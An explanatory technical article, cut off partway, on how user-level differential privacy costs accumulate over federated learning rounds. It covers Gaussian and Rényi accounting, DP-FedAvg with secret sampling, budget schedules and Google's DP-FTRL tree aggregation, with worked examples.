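# User-level differential privacy over many rounds of federated learning, and when the privacy cost stops growing

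## User-level privacy in federated learning and how its cost adds up over rounds

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device, such as a phone, improves a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which coordinates the training. User-level differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how well an attacker can work out from the resulting model whether a given person's whole dataset was used in training. Engineers achieve it by capping each participant's influence and adding random noise.

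Training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and each round reuses the same people's data. Standard accounting adds up the privacy loss from every round, so the guarantee weakens for as long as training continues. From 2021 on, theorists proved that the loss levels off for some kinds of noisy training. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2024) aims to extend this result to federated learning. Such proofs rely on conditions about what the attacker sees and how training behaves, and the loss may level off at a value too high to protect anyone. Judging these proofs requires understanding the standard accounting.

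### How a round of training works

A user, often called a "client", is a person or device that holds a local dataset and takes part in training. Users vary widely in size. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) separates "cross-device" systems, which have large numbers of mobile devices, from "cross-silo" systems, which have a small number of organisations. If the user is a hospital, hiding one user means hiding the hospital and all its patients together.

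At the start of a round the server sends out the current model, which is a long list of numbers. Each user then takes K local steps. In one step the device computes a gradient on its own records (the direction in which the model's error on those records rises fastest) and moves the model a little the opposite way. After K steps the device subtracts the model it received from the model it now has and uploads the difference, its update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old model:

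new model = old model + (sum of the m users' updates) / m

The next round starts from there, and training ends after T rounds. Users could instead send a single gradient each round, but averaging locally trained models typically takes fewer rounds (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026, *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*).

Users never send their raw records, but every update and every averaged model depends on them. Fu and colleagues list attacks that reconstruct training records from model parameters, and others that infer whether a record was used in training. Averaging over many people protects them less than it seems to when the averages are repeated. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who regularly receives a count of staff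 in pre-natal care. The employer can't learn anything about a particular person from one count, but if the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer has learned something very private about that person.

### What differential privacy promises, and to whom

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomised procedure on two datasets that differ in one respect. Researchers call such datasets neighbours. In the form that Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give, a procedure M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

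Pr[M(S) in E] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(S′) in E] + delta

Here M is the entire training process, including its noise, and the probabilities come from the noise alone. Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At epsilon = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour; at epsilon = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at epsilon = 10 it is 22,026. Delta is an extra probability added to this limit. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that a procedure can satisfy the definition and still, with probability delta, expose a person's secret completely. The usual advice is therefore to set delta far below one divided by the number of contributors. The examples below use delta = 0.00001, which suits a few thousand contributors by that advice.

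The same inequality limits how well an attacker can tell from the finished model whether Alice's data was used in training. If the attacker accepts a false alarm in 1% of the cases where her data was not used, then with epsilon = 1 they can detect it in at most about 2.7% of the cases where it was. This bound holds whatever else the attacker knows. The standard test case is an attacker who already has everyone's data except the target's, which Kulynych and Honkela (2026) call a strong adversary in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

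What the guarantee protects depends on which collections of local datasets count as neighbours. Sun and colleagues use sample-level privacy, where neighbouring collections differ in one record on one user's device. Under user-level privacy, they differ in one user's entire dataset. Suppose someone has typed five thousand messages on a phone. Sample-level privacy hides whether any particular message was among them, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records that change together, so a health complaint mentioned in four hundred of the messages can still be detected. User-level privacy hides all five thousand messages together.

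The terminology here can be misleading. Sun and colleagues use "client-level" to describe noise that each client adds before uploading, but the guarantee they prove is sample-level. Definitions of neighbouring datasets also vary. Some authors remove a user, while others replace one user's data with another's, which can move the sum of the updates twice as far. The calculations below use removal. Under replacement, every value of mu in them would double.

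### Clipping, noise and the cost of one round

Noise can hide Alice only if her influence is limited, and a raw update can be any size. The system therefore clips updates by scaling any that are longer than the clipping threshold C down to length C. It sums the clipped updates and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each coordinate of the sum, where z is the noise multiplier. Then it divides the result by m.

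With a clipping norm C = 1, a noise multiplier z = 10 and 10,000 users, clipping shrinks an update of length 5 to a fifth of its size. The noise in the averaged model has standard deviation 0.001 in any one direction, while Alice can shift the average by at most 0.0001. The noise is ten times her largest possible influence, so it hides her contribution. If all 10,000 users push the same way with updates of length 1, the average moves by 1, which is a thousand times the noise in that direction, so their shared signal survives. Because clipping applies to the whole update, these numbers are the same whether Alice took one local step or fifty.

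Gaussian differential privacy turns the ratio of influence to noise into a measure. Imagine an attacker who knows everyone else's updates in the round and subtracts them from the noisy sum. What remains is either pure noise or noise plus Alice's clipped update. Only the direction of that update carries any evidence. Along it the attacker has a single number, drawn from a Gaussian centred at 0 if Alice was absent and at C if she was present, with standard deviation zC either way. Dividing by zC gives two bell curves of unit variance whose centres lie 1/z apart. Dong and colleagues define mu-Gaussian differential privacy by this game: a procedure has it if telling neighbours apart is at least as hard as telling a draw from a unit-variance Gaussian at 0 from a draw from one at mu. One round with every user present therefore costs

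mu = 1/z

The privacy guarantee does not depend on the size of the model, even with millions of parameters. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) states the theorem in this form for vector outputs. For an attacker with false-alarm rate a, the best possible detection rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + mu), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x. At z = 10, mu is 0.1, and an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms detects Alice at most 6.1% of the time, compared with 5% for blind guessing.

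As a rough scale, Dong and colleagues regard mu = 0.5 as reasonably private, mu = 1 as borderline, and mu = 3 as basically non-private. At mu = 3, an attacker can keep both kinds of error to about 7%.

### Three attackers

A final-model-only observer sees only the finished model. A stranger who downloads a released model is such an observer, provided that all training participants kept the earlier versions to themselves.

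An every-round observer sees the model after each round. This takes no break-in, because users must receive the current model to train on it, and anyone with an enrolled phone and some technical skill can save it. *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an adversary can compare consecutive models to isolate what individual data points contributed. A guarantee that covers only the final model does not protect against this.

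If the server adds the noise, its operator sees every clipped update without noise, so the guarantee above protects users from everyone except the operator. Users can instead add noise themselves before uploading. Fu and colleagues explain the strict version of this, local differential privacy, which requires any two inputs a user might have to lead to similar uploads. The protection against the operator depends on how much noise each user adds. To give the sum a standard deviation of zC, each of m users needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only zC/√m. With 10,000 users and z = 10, that is a tenth of C, and the mu against an operator who reads Alice's upload on its own is √m/z = 10 after one round.

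Secure aggregation closes that gap with cryptographic protocols that, as Vargas Guerrero and colleagues put it, let the server observe only the combined sum of the updates. In the system that Wei and colleagues built, each user adds noise to the gradient, splits it into random-looking shares and sends them to several intermediate servers. These servers add up the shares they receive, and the main server can reconstruct only the total. Because the operator in the example now sees only the sum, the privacy cost returns to mu = 0.1 per round, as long as the other users add their noise. The noise is still necessary. Fu and colleagues stress that secure computation leaves the final output unprotected, and releasing a precise sum every round would allow the same attack the employer used on the counts.

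An observer who sees every round also sees the final model. Dong and colleagues prove that processing an output, which includes discarding part of it, cannot make it more revealing. Any privacy cost computed for the every-round observer is therefore also an upper limit for an observer who sees only the final model.

### Why the cost grows with the square root of T

Suppose every user takes part in all T rounds and the attacker observes every round. Each round gives the attacker another noisy view of the same data. In one round, noise of size 10 hides Alice's update of size 1. Over 100 rounds, her updates reinforce one another and add up to 100, while the noise, drawn anew each time, partly cancels and grows only to 10 × √100 = 100, the same size as her total.

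Steinke's treatment makes this exact through the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is if Alice took part than if she did not. For one round of Gaussian noise the loss is itself Gaussian, with mean 1/(2z²) and variance 1/z². The losses of successive rounds add, so after T rounds the total has mean T/(2z²) and variance T/z². A single release with mu = √T/z has exactly this loss, so

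mu after T rounds = √T / z

Composition combines the privacy guarantees of several releases from the same data. Dong and colleagues prove that when rounds have different values of mu, the total mu is the square root of the sum of their squares. This holds even when each release depends on the earlier ones, as in federated learning, where round 50 starts from the model that round 49 produced. The theorem requires each round to meet its own limit for every possible history of earlier releases. Clipping ensures this because Alice's update has length at most C whatever model her phone receives.

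Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced, keeps the same books in another currency. It measures the distance between the output distributions P and Q on neighbouring datasets by the Rényi divergence of order alpha, for any alpha above 1:

D(P‖Q) = 1/(alpha − 1) × log of the average of (P/Q)^alpha, with outputs drawn from Q

Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs that would be very revealing. At any fixed order, the costs of successive releases add. One round of Gaussian noise has a cost of alpha/(2z²), so the cost of T rounds is T × alpha/(2z²), which grows linearly with T. This is consistent with mu growing as the square root of T, because the Rényi cost equals alpha × mu²/2. Mironov observes that n Gaussian releases with noise sigma are as revealing as one release with noise sigma/√n, so a hundred rounds at z = 10 have the same privacy cost as one round at z = 1.

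### A worked example with z = 10

With a noise multiplier of 10, the rule gives mu = √100/10 = 1 after 100 rounds, mu = √400/10 = 2 after 400, and mu = √10,000/10 = 10 after 10,000. Most published guarantees come as an epsilon at some fixed delta, so these numbers need converting. For Gaussian noise Dong and colleagues give an exact formula:

delta = Φ(−epsilon/mu + mu/2) − e^epsilon × Φ(−epsilon/mu − mu/2)

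The formula gives delta for a given epsilon, and there is no simple way to solve it for epsilon. Instead, one fixes delta at 0.00001 and searches numerically for the matching epsilon. Delta falls as epsilon rises, so only one value matches.

For 100 rounds, mu is 1 and epsilon is about 4.38. With epsilon = 4.38, the first term is Φ(−4.38 + 0.5) = Φ(−3.88) = 0.0000522, and the second is e^4.38 × Φ(−4.88) = 79.84 × 0.00000053 = 0.0000423. The difference is 0.0000099, just under the target.

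For 400 rounds, mu = 2. At epsilon = 10, the first term is Φ(−5 + 1) = Φ(−4) = 0.0000317, and the second is e^10 × Φ(−6) = 22,026 × 0.000000000987 = 0.0000217. The difference is again very nearly 0.00001, so epsilon is 10.0.

For 10,000 rounds, mu = 10 and the search ends near epsilon = 91.8. The first term is Φ(−9.18 + 5) = Φ(−4.18) = 0.0000146. The second term is e^91.8, about 7.4 × 10^39, multiplied by Φ(−14.18), about 6.1 × 10^−46, which gives 0.0000045. The difference is 0.0000101, which is close enough to the target.

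Rényi accounting gives a somewhat larger epsilon. Mironov's conversion adds log(1/delta)/(alpha − 1) to the Rényi cost, and the order alpha is chosen to minimize the total. For 100 rounds, the Rényi cost is alpha/2 and log(1/delta) is 11.51. The best order is about 5.8, which gives a total of 2.9 + 2.4 = 5.3, compared with the exact value of 4.38. The difference comes from the conversion, since the composition step is lossless.

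| Rounds T | mu | Epsilon at delta = 0.00001, exact | Epsilon through Rényi privacy | Best detection rate at 1 false alarm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 2 | 10 | 11.6 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | 98 | practically 100% |

The oldest composition rule, which adds up the epsilons and the deltas, would have given a much looser bound. For 100 rounds at epsilon = 0.34 and delta = 0.00001 each, it gives epsilon = 34 and delta = 0.001. That guarantee is too weak to be useful, although the actual privacy level after 100 rounds is borderline on Dong and colleagues' scale.

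With z = 10, the exact privacy guarantee is also too weak to be useful after 10,000 rounds. By then mu = 10, and an attacker can keep both the false positive and false negative rates below one in a million. Finishing 10,000 rounds at mu = 1 would require z = 100. The noise in the average is zC/m, so it would grow tenfold unless each round also had ten times as many users, who may not be available. With z = 10, a target of mu = 0.5 allows only 25 rounds.

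Epsilon overstates the privacy loss in the middle rows. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a training run with noisy gradients in which an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms can detect a record at most 61% of the time. Someone who knew only the run's epsilon at delta = 0.00001 could guarantee only a limit of 99.95%. They argue for reporting mu instead, partly because epsilons at different deltas are not comparable. For example, a realistic procedure with epsilon = 8 at delta = 0.000000001 can be more private in every respect than one with epsilon = 6 at delta = 0.00001. Kulynych and Honkela suggest dividing epsilon by five as a cautious conversion to mu, so mu = 1 corresponds to epsilon = 5 in the original definition, which has no delta.

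### When the rule is exact

For an observer who sees every round, the square-root rule is exact if Alice's clipped update has length C in every round. The attacker sees the model that each round started from, so the other users' updates are the same whether or not she took part, and only her own update differs. Each round then costs exactly 1/z, and the rounds combine without loss. Steinke's optimality result similarly requires that neighbouring datasets reaching the worst case actually exist. Tests have found such datasets. Gomez and colleagues report that when auditors can choose the entire training set, the privacy loss they can demonstrate nearly matches the numerical accounting for noisy training, though the sets they choose are often pathological.

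Ordinary users are less exposed than the worst case. If Alice's clipped updates never exceed length C/2, her exposure after 400 rounds is at most mu = 1, so the computed value of 2 is an overestimate. An operator cannot publish the smaller figure as a guarantee, because it depends on her private data and another user's updates may reach length C in every round.

The rule is also only an upper limit for an observer who sees just the final model. Sun and colleagues object that composition becomes arbitrarily loose over long training and implies, contrary to experience, that protection eventually vanishes. Their objection applies only when the attacker sees less than every round, because protection does vanish against someone who sees every round if the user's update always reaches the threshold. But hiding the intermediate models is not enough by itself to stop the privacy cost from growing.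 Suppose the gradients don't depend on the current model, so Alice sends the same update of length C each time. Before division by m, the final model contains T copies of it, a shift of TC, under accumulated noise of √T × zC. The ratio is again √T/z, so hiding the intermediate models has not improved her privacy. A bound that stops growing requires a further condition, such as a limit on how far the model can move.

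The example assumes that every user takes part in every round, which few large systems attempt. A user who takes part in 100 of 10,000 rounds accumulates privacy loss only over those 100, which gives mu = 1 at z = 10. If the server also picks participants at random and keeps its choices secret, the loss is smaller still.

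## A next-word model trained with DP-FedAvg

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word works best if its model has learned from what people type on phones, which includes passwords, private messages and search queries. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues at Google introduced DP-FedAvg, a training algorithm designed with this problem in mind. In addition to the usual clipping and noise, it chooses each round's participants at random and keeps the choice secret.

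### One round of DP-FedAvg

At the start of each round, the server selects each of the N users independently with probability q, so the number of participants varies around an average of qN. The selected users' devices download the current model.

Each device splits its data into small batches and takes one local step per batch. In the main experiments, a user had 1,600 tokens (roughly, words) and a batch held 80, so one pass over the data took 20 local steps. After each step, if the device's copy of the model is farther than C from the model it downloaded, the device moves the copy straight back toward the downloaded model until the distance is C. The update it uploads at the end therefore has length at most C.

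The server adds up the updates and divides by qN, the expected number of participants, even if a few more or fewer took part. Dividing by the actual number would let Alice's presence change the denominator as well as the sum, which would double the proven limit on her influence. The server then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC/(qN) to every coordinate of the average, adds the result to the model, and records the round in a running account of the privacy loss.

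### Why extra local steps add no privacy cost

The privacy loss from a round doesn't depend on how many local steps Alice takes, because clipping applies to her whole update and an attacker never sees her copy of the model between steps.

Local training helps save privacy budget because it makes each user's update larger relative to the noise and reduces the number of rounds needed. McMahan and colleagues compared DP-FedAvg with a variant in which each user sends a single gradient step per round, and found that DP-FedAvg gave the better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

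This works only if the system clips the whole update. In *On the Practicality of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also add noise only after the last local step, but they clip each gradient instead. Doubling the number of local steps then doubles the update's maximum length, so the standard deviation of the noise has to double too.

Clipping the total reduces accuracy because it discards part of any update longer than C. Raising C keeps more of the update but requires more noise. In the next-word experiments, clipping at any C between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect on how fast the model learned.

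### Keeping the choice of users secret

Suppose q = 0.01, z = 1 and training lasts 5,000 rounds. Alice takes part in about 50 of them. If the attacker knows which 50, composition gives mu = √50, about 7.1, which is effectively no protection. If the attacker doesn't know, each of the 5,000 noisy averages has only a 1% chance of containing her update. This helps because, as *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) explains, she has perfect privacy in any round that does not select her. Researchers call the gain amplification by sampling.

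The size of the gain follows from the privacy loss. Along the direction of Alice's update, and in units of the noise, the attacker has one number x per round. If Alice never takes part, x comes from a standard Gaussian. If she is among the users, x comes from that same Gaussian with probability 1 − q and from one centred at 1/z with probability q. The second case makes x more likely than the first by the factor

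1 − q + q × exp(x/z − 1/(2z²))

The privacy loss is the logarithm of this factor. For small q it is close to q × (exp(x/z − 1/(2z²)) − 1), which has variance q² × (exp(1/z²) − 1). Losses add across rounds, so after T rounds the variance is T times larger, and by the central limit theorem the total is approximately Gaussian. A single Gaussian release has a loss with variance mu². Setting the two equal gives the formula that Bu and colleagues derived:

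mu ≈ q × √(T × (exp(1/z²) − 1))

| Rounds T | Rounds Alice joins, on average | mu if the attacker knows which | mu if the choice stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.93 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 14.1 | 1.85 |

Keeping the sample secret cuts the privacy cost by a factor of more than seven, but the cost in both columns still grows with the square root of T, doubling when T quadruples. At these settings, mu reaches 3, which Dong and colleagues regard as basically non-private, after about 52,000 rounds.

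The formula is an approximation. According to *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021), it is not a strict upper bound and is likely to be inaccurate for small numbers of rounds. The last column also doesn't account for the server, which knows which users it picked.

### The moments accountant

For a strict bound, McMahan and colleagues use the moments accountant, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced for training on random batches of records. It tracks the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × privacy loss), called the moment of order λ, for a range of λ. This moment is λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1, so the method is Rényi accounting with random sampling built in. The conversion to epsilon works as before. The accountant adds log(1/delta)/λ to the total Rényi divergence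 and picks the λ that gives the smallest result. With q = 0.01, z = 4, delta = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, it gives an epsilon of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier general composition theorem.

The conversion from moments to epsilon can make the privacy cost look as if it has stopped growing. In McMahan and colleagues' calculation for a billion users, with 1,000 per round and z = 1, epsilon rises only from 0.84 after one round to 0.88 after a million. This is because epsilon includes the term log(1/delta)/λ from the first round. They set delta to N^(−1.1), so log(1/delta) is 22.8, and the term alone is 0.84 at an order λ of about 27. The moments' contribution grows with every round but stays small compared with this term.

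The growth in epsilon is easier to see with a smaller population. With a million users and the same 1,000 per round, epsilon is 1.17 after one round, 1.39 after 10,000, 2.44 after 100,000 and 8.13 after a million. This bound is not convergent, since it keeps growing with T instead of staying below a constant.

### The Reddit experiment

McMahan and colleagues used public Reddit posts, which they could group by author, so that others could reproduce the work. They kept 763,430 users with 1,600 tokens each. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state. It had 1.35 million parameters and a dictionary of 10,000 words. Its score is how often its first guess is the correct next word. Scores on this task are low for any model, since most sentences can continue in many ways.

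| Expected users per round | C | Noise in the average (standard deviation) | Epsilon at delta = 10⁻⁹ | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no privacy | none | 0 | none | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

All rows are for 5,000 rounds, and z is 1 in every private row. The most accurate private model loses 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, compared with the 2.5 points the team had seen lost from training on the wrong kind of text. Protecting users' privacy mainly requires more computation. Training for 4,980 rounds with 5,000 users each takes about 60 times as much work as the 4,120 rounds with 100 users that the ordinary model needed for the same accuracy. With 100 users per round and C = 20, reaching z = 1 would have required noise of 0.2 in the average, which destroys accuracy.

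The accuracies in the private rows are estimates. Training with thousands of users per round took a lot of computation, so the team trained with about 100 per round, kept the clipping and the noise in the average the same, and calculated what epsilon would have been with the larger groups. The noise multiplier in the run behind the 17.49% figure was therefore only 0.02, too small to give meaningful privacy. To test this shortcut, they trained two models at noise 0.012, one with 100 expected users per round and one with 1,250, and the accuracy curves were almost identical. The estimate is probably fair, since larger groups generally help training, though the gains shrink as the groups grow.

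For the first private row, q is 0.0065 and the approximate formula gives mu = 0.61, which is between reasonably private and borderline on the scale of Dong and colleagues. At delta = 10⁻⁹, this mu converts to an epsilon of about 3.6, while the accountant gives 4.6. Some of the difference is slack in the accountant and some may be error in the approximation, so the larger number is the one to rely on. The guarantee holds against an observer who sees every round but doesn't know who took part. If the same training had continued for 20,000 rounds, mu would have been 1.2.

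### Stopping when the budget is spent

Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning: A Client Level Perspective*, independently proposed a similar algorithm in which the privacy budget determines when training ends. They fix epsilon at 8 and use the moments accountant to calculate delta after each round. Once delta passes a preset threshold, the server stops and returns the current model.

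The paper tests the method on handwritten digits, giving each simulated user 600 images, usually of only two different digits. With 100 users, the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds, and the model classified 78% of test images correctly. With 1,000 users, the budget lasted 54 rounds and accuracy reached 92%. With 10,000 users, it lasted 412 rounds and accuracy reached 96%. Without privacy, training with 100 users reached 97% in 380 rounds. The paper suggests that several hundred hospitals could use the method, although its results for groups of that size are well short of the non-private model.

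The guarantees are weaker than those for the Reddit model. For 1,000 users, the setting was an epsilon of 8 at delta = 0.00001, which corresponds to a mu of about 1.7. For 100 users, the delta threshold was 0.001, only a tenth of one divided by the number of users. The server also set C in each round to the median length of the users' updates without adding noise to it, which the paper concedes is "strictly speaking" a violation of privacy. The dataset has just 60,000 images, so in the largest test each image appeared about a hundred times, spread over different users.

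### The best number of rounds

An operator can also choose T first and then add enough noise to stay within the budget. Without sampling, z has to grow with √T. Sampling changes the values of z but barely changes this growth. For q = 0.01 and a budget of mu = 1, the formula gives z = 0.95 for 5,000 rounds, 1.57 for 20,000 and 2.9 for 80,000. Each extra round brings the model closer to a good solution but requires more noise in every round, so at some point adding another round makes the model worse.

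Wei, Li and colleagues (2020), in *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, analysed this trade-off. Despite the title, their neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so the guarantee is sample-level. Each user adds noise before uploading, because they want protection from a server that follows the rules but is curious. They assume a convex, smooth loss that satisfies a further condition ruling out flat regions away from the minimum. If all users take part, their bound on the expected gap between the final loss and the best possible loss has the form

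A^T × G + (1 − A^T) × B × T

G is the initial gap, and A is a number below 1 that describes how much a noiseless round shrinks it. B is the effect of the noise and is proportional to log(1/delta)/epsilon². As T grows, the first term shrinks quickly and the second grows almost in proportion to T.

For example, with G = 1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.0005, the bound is 0.100 after 50 rounds, falls to 0.054 at about 90 rounds, and is back at 0.100 after 200. Halving epsilon makes B four times as large, which lowers the best number of rounds to about 62 and raises the bound there to 0.16. The best training run is therefore shorter under a stricter privacy budget. *Balancing Privacy and Performance for Private Federated Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives an explicit formula for the best number of iterations of a related algorithm. That number grows with the logarithm of epsilon², so each halving of epsilon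 shortens the best run by the same number of iterations.

In practice A, B and G are unknown, and searching for the best T requires many training runs. Wei, Li and colleagues propose adjusting T during training instead. Whenever the test loss improves by less than 0.001 in a round, the server cuts the number of remaining rounds, for example by a tenth, and the users recalculate their noise so that the remaining privacy budget runs out at the new final round. A run planned for 200 rounds that stalls at round 100 would end at round 190, with slightly less noise from then on.

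In experiments with 50 users on digit recognition and other tasks, the method came close to the result of searching for the best T, and did better at larger epsilons. The loss also fell and then rose for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The privacy analysis has a gap, because users report the model's test performance to the server but the calculation covers only the noisy updates.

Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, found the same pattern in simulations with two kinds of regression under a fixed mu, again at the sample level. The error fell at first and then rose as they added iterations, so they use fewer rounds. One of their methods averages models that users have trained alone, then has each user make one correction based on the curvature of the loss. It needs only two rounds of communication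 and is close to the best achievable error, as long as there are not too many users for the total amount of data.

Training for more rounds than the best T does not always greatly increase the error. Fu, Zhou and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise and a fixed number of local steps per round, the error of DP-FedAvg can level off at a constant as the number of rounds grows. With Laplace noise, for which they add up the privacy loss linearly over the rounds, the error keeps growing.

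### Saving privacy budget for later rounds

So far every round has used an equal share of the privacy budget, but some evidence suggests this is wasteful. Geyer, Klein and Nabi found that early rounds tolerate more noise because users' updates are then large and similar to one another. They got better models by starting with few participants and adding more later. McMahan and colleagues kept the privacy loss per round the same but lowered C and the noise together after 4,885 rounds, which also helped.

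Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, turned this into a user-level schedule. Each user has a saving phase, when the server picks them with a probability lower than q, followed by a spending phase. A round's Rényi privacy loss is proportional to the square of that probability, so halving the probability cuts the loss to a quarter. Before each round, the algorithm sets the user's noise as if the remaining budget had to last for all remaining rounds at the full rate. Unused budget therefore accumulates, and the noise shrinks over time.

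Suppose there are 100 rounds and Alice saves for the first 50 at half the usual rate. Her first round uses 0.25% of her budget instead of 1%. After round 50 she has 84% left, so each of the last 50 rounds can use 1.7%, and the noise in those rounds can be about 23% lower than if every round used an equal share.

The experiments had 100 users with uneven data. In one comparison every user had epsilon = 10 and delta = 0.00001. In the other, three groups of users had different budgets, which were 10, 20 and 30 for clothing images and census data and 10, 15 and 20 for digits.

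| Test accuracy | Clothing images | Digits | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 72.95% | 90.23% | 78.93% |
| Epsilon 10, equal spending | 64.8% | 76.79% | 60.12% |
| Epsilon 10, saving first | 67.90% | 80.2% | 72.14% |
| Mixed budgets, equal spending | 65.45% | 76.94% | 70.93% |
| Mixed budgets, saving first | 70.57% | 83.83% | 77.53% |

Saving first gives a gain of 3 to 12 percentage points when every user has an epsilon of 10, and 5 to 7 points with mixed budgets. These gains are useful, but the privacy budgets are very loose. At this delta, an epsilon of 10 corresponds to a mu of 2, and an epsilon of 20 or 30 to a mu well above 3. With only 100 users, each user's contribution is harder to hide, and the results don't show how much saving would help a system with hundreds of thousands of users and a mu below 1.

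The server sets the schedule before training, using only the users' budgets, so the schedule reveals nothing about anyone's data. Kiani and colleagues found that switching from saving to spending halfway through usually works well. Testing several switching points on the private data and keeping the best one could improve accuracy, but each test would use up some privacy budget.

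## Google's keyboard models, where cost follows participation

DP-FedAvg's privacy guarantee depends on the server picking each user by an independent random draw and keeping the draw secret. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, trains its language models on phones that contact the server only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the server has to choose among whichever phones are available. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server can either take them all, which leaves no randomness to hide anyone's participation, or wait for more phones.

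The choice isn't uniform over longer periods either. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available to Google's server, but only 8.5 million contributed. Phones that connected often or at unpopular hours were more likely to be selected, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Google ran DP-FedAvg on phones from 2020 and tested the models for memorised text, but without uniform sampling it could not prove a strong privacy guarantee. In 2022 it announced a keyboard model trained with DP-FTRL, an algorithm from *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) that was designed to work without keeping secret who took part.

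### Paying for participations

With independent noise, only the rounds that Alice's phone joins cost her any privacy. If she takes part k times and the attacker knows when, composition gives

mu = √k / z

The formula for mu does not include the total number of rounds T. At z = 7, a phone that takes part four times has mu = 0.29 whether training lasts 1,000 rounds or 100,000. A phone that took part in every round of a 1,000-round training run would have mu = 4.5.

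Additional rounds add to the privacy loss when they bring users back. If N phones take turns and each round uses m of them, a phone returns after N/m rounds at the earliest. Google estimates 4.21 million phones for its Spanish model in Spain and uses 6,500 per round, so each phone could take one turn in about 647 rounds. With perfect turn-taking at z = 7, mu would be 0.14 for the first 647 rounds, 0.20 up to round 1,294 and 0.25 up to round 1,941. Mu rises in steps, and over many steps it again grows with the square root of T. It stays flat only if the number of phones grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

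Because the privacy cost rises in steps, it matters when training stops. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a 2,000-round run in which a phone can return after 999 rounds at the earliest. A phone could then take part in rounds 1, 1,000 and 1,999, and stopping at round 1,998 would remove the third participation with almost no loss of accuracy.

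Independent noise at z = 7 hurts accuracy because, after 2,000 rounds, the noise in the sum of all updates has a standard deviation of √2,000 × 7C, or 313C. DP-FTRL trains a usable model with the same noise multiplier by making the noise in different rounds cancel.

### Noise that cancels in the running sum

The model after round t is the starting model plus the sum of the averaged updates so far, scaled by a step size. Its quality therefore depends more on the accuracy of this running sum than on that of any single round. Kairouz and colleagues keep the sum in a binary tree. Each leaf represents one round, and each node above the leaves holds the total for a block of 2, 4, 8 or more consecutive rounds. The server adds independent noise with standard deviation zC to each node once, and builds each running sum from as few nodes as possible.

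After round 7, for example, the sum combines three nodes, which cover rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains three draws of noise. After round 8, a single node covers all eight rounds, and the server replaces the three old draws with one new one. This amounts to subtracting earlier noise in a later round.

The price is that Alice's update now enters several nodes. In a run of 2,048 rounds the blocks have sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048, which makes 12 levels, and one participation touches one node on each. Twelve noisy views of the same update cost

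mu = √12 / z

This is 3.5 times the mu of one participation under independent noise with the same z. At equal privacy, with mu = 1 for a phone that takes part once, independent noise needs z = 1 and the tree needs z = 3.46.

| After round | Noise in the running sum, independent | Noise in the running sum, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0C | 3.5C |
| 63 | 7.9C | 8.5C |
| 1,024 | 32C | 3.5C |
| 2,047 | 45C | 11.5C |
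| 2,048 | 45C | 3.5C |

The tree is worse at the start and better from round 64 on. Its privacy loss depends on the number of rounds only through the number of levels. Doubling the run to 4,096 rounds adds one level, which raises the mu of a single participation by about 4%.

In experiments on public data, Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL gave much better accuracy than independent noise without secret sampling. At larger epsilons, it also did better than independent noise with secret sampling.

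### When the same phone comes back

A phone that returns may contribute twice to the same node. Its influence on that node is then 2C, and since privacy losses add as squares, the node costs four times as much as a node it touches once. Kairouz and colleagues show that the total is

mu² = (sum over all nodes of the squared number of participations in the node) / z²

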